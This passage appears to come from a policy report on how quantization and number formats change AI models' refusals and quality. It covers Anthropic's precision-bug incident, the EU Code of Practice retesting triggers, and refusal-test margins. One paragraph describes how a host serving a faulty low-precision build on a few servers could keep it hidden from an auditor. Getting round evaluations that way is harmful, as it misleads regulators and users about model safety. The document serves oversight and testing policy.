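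Anthropic first added a workaround for the precision error. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the error and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. This bug caused the poor replies in August. Anthropic fixed it by switching to an exact method and using FP32 for more of the calculation, which was slightly slower.

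The company's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations and releasing changes to a small group first. They missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A refusal test might have missed it too, since whether the bug appeared depended on conditions such as batch size. Repeating the same test would not necessarily have helped if no run used the conditions that caused the fault.

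Another of the three faults sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, about 0.8% of them at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the affected period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. These averages are misleading because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated problems while most had none. If a host ran a faulty low-precision build on a few servers and routed requests this way, an auditor with one account would probably reach only the working servers.

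Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Customers can't check this claim, which is about quality and doesn't specify number formats. The account gives the precision of the final probability calculation but not the precision of Claude's weights.

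### When EU rules call for a new evaluation

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test the most advanced models.

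The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Most small chat models that people run on laptops are far below that threshold. The people who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties.

The chapter never mentions quantization or numerical precision, but several of its provisions could apply. The last column of this table is interpretation:

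| Provision | Operative words | Possible effect on a precision change |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "model" | Includes versions that "are used widely" | An FP8 build that serves most customers is part of what the developer must assess |
| Measure 7.1 | "a description of the model versions" | The developer should tell regulators about builds that differ in risk |
| Measure 7.6 | "have changed or will change materially" | A new assessment is due if rounding materially changes what the model can do or tends to do |
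| Appendix 3.2 | "match the expected use context" | Capability tests should reflect how people will use the model |
| Appendix 3.3 | "the extent to which their mitigations work as planned" | Refusal tests should cover the builds whose refusals protect the public |

Measure 7.6 comes closest to a rule on retesting. Its examples of material changes are further training, new tools and more compute at inference. Converting a model to FP8 isn't among them, but the list is only illustrative. If a deliberate change is material, the developer must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model.

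A developer can't tell whether refusals have changed materially without measuring them. Measure 1.2 offers a practical way to do this, because it calls for lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" that developers define themselves. The measure permits but doesn't require developers to make every new number format a trigger point, run a refusal test, and start a full assessment only if the result has shifted.

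The chapter also gives developers lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. For example, they needn't arrange an independent external evaluation. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on capability benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. There must also be "no known differences" that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. If the comparison can apply to two builds of one model, as the definition of "model" suggests, most quantized builds would easily meet the capability condition.

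A build that refuses less often after quantization should have more difficulty meeting the other condition, but a developer that never tests the build won't know that its refusals have changed. The European Commission's text limits this loophole by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty, and published evidence that quantization can change refusals gives developers reason to expect a difference. A regulator could therefore reasonably reject a claim of similar safety supported only by capability scores.

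Other provisions support testing only once. Developers needn't repeat assessments that are "still appropriate", and they must try to measure a model's full capabilities, which suggests testing the highest-precision build. Together, the provisions fit a policy of testing dangerous capabilities in the reference build and checking refusals in the builds that people use.

The chapter gives independent evaluators some protection against restrictive contracts. Signatories agree to give them free access and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing, subject to conditions. But this access covers the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. A cheaper 4-bit build would normally be neither, so evaluators might have no right to free access to it.

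The duties fall on developers that sign the code, but many of the people who change a model's precision are publishers and hosts. Abraham and Bucknall note that the Commission's guidelines use computing power as an indicative threshold for when changing somebody else's model counts as a substantial modification. Rounding a finished model takes very little computing compared with training it, so by that threshold a publisher who converted a model to 4 bits would almost certainly not take on the developer's duties, even if the conversion removed most of the model's refusals.

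### Other rules and standards

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Whether rounding counts as a substantial modification is open to interpretation. Ferrara wants evaluators to record the precision because, he says, rules such as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act increasingly depend on evaluations.

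Technical guidance is less binding. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, is a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models and was open for comment until 31 March 2026. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out red-teaming and even automated refusal tests. It therefore contains no specific advice on the tests that quantization is most likely to affect.

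Developers also set rules for themselves. According to a summary of the GPT-5.5 system card by 4o4 AI, a third-party website, OpenAI generally applies the main model's results to GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that uses more parallel computing, but tests Pro separately where the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks". The same criterion would make sense for number formats, but a developer would need some evidence about each format to apply it.

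Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers. A change that shifted capability scores or refusals beyond a set limit would require a full evaluation. A smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Changes to parts of the surrounding system, such as safety filters and system prompts, would require disclosure whether or not behaviour changed.

The proposal treats quantization as a change to the model and doesn't include number formats in its list of system parts. On a narrow reading, a host could switch from BF16 to FP8 without telling anyone, provided it found no measurable change in behaviour. Adding the weight and cache formats to the list would close this gap with little extra work, since the host already knows them.

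MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware run by the industry group MLCommons, already requires quantized models in its main category to keep a fixed share of the reference model's accuracy, commonly 99% or 99.9%. If the reference model scores 80%, a quantized model must score at least 79.2% to meet a 99% target. The rule doesn't require a particular number format, so companies can quantize the model for speed with any permitted method that reaches the target.

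A safety rule could work in a similar way, but a percentage of the refusal rate would be a poor target. Suppose the reference model refuses 95% of harmful requests. A build that kept 99% of that rate would refuse 94.05%, so it would answer 5.95% of harmful requests instead of 5%, an increase of almost a fifth. If 10% of prompts switch between refusal and answer from one build to the other, reliably detecting a shift that small takes about 8,700 prompts. A 99.9% target would require about 870,000.

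A fixed margin in percentage points, like Kaya's limit of five, is easier to interpret, and testers can set it to suit the number of prompts they can run. It should limit both increases and decreases in the refusal rate, because a build can meet a minimum rate by refusing harmless requests as well. MLPerf's accuracy target needs no upper limit because higher accuracy is always welcome.
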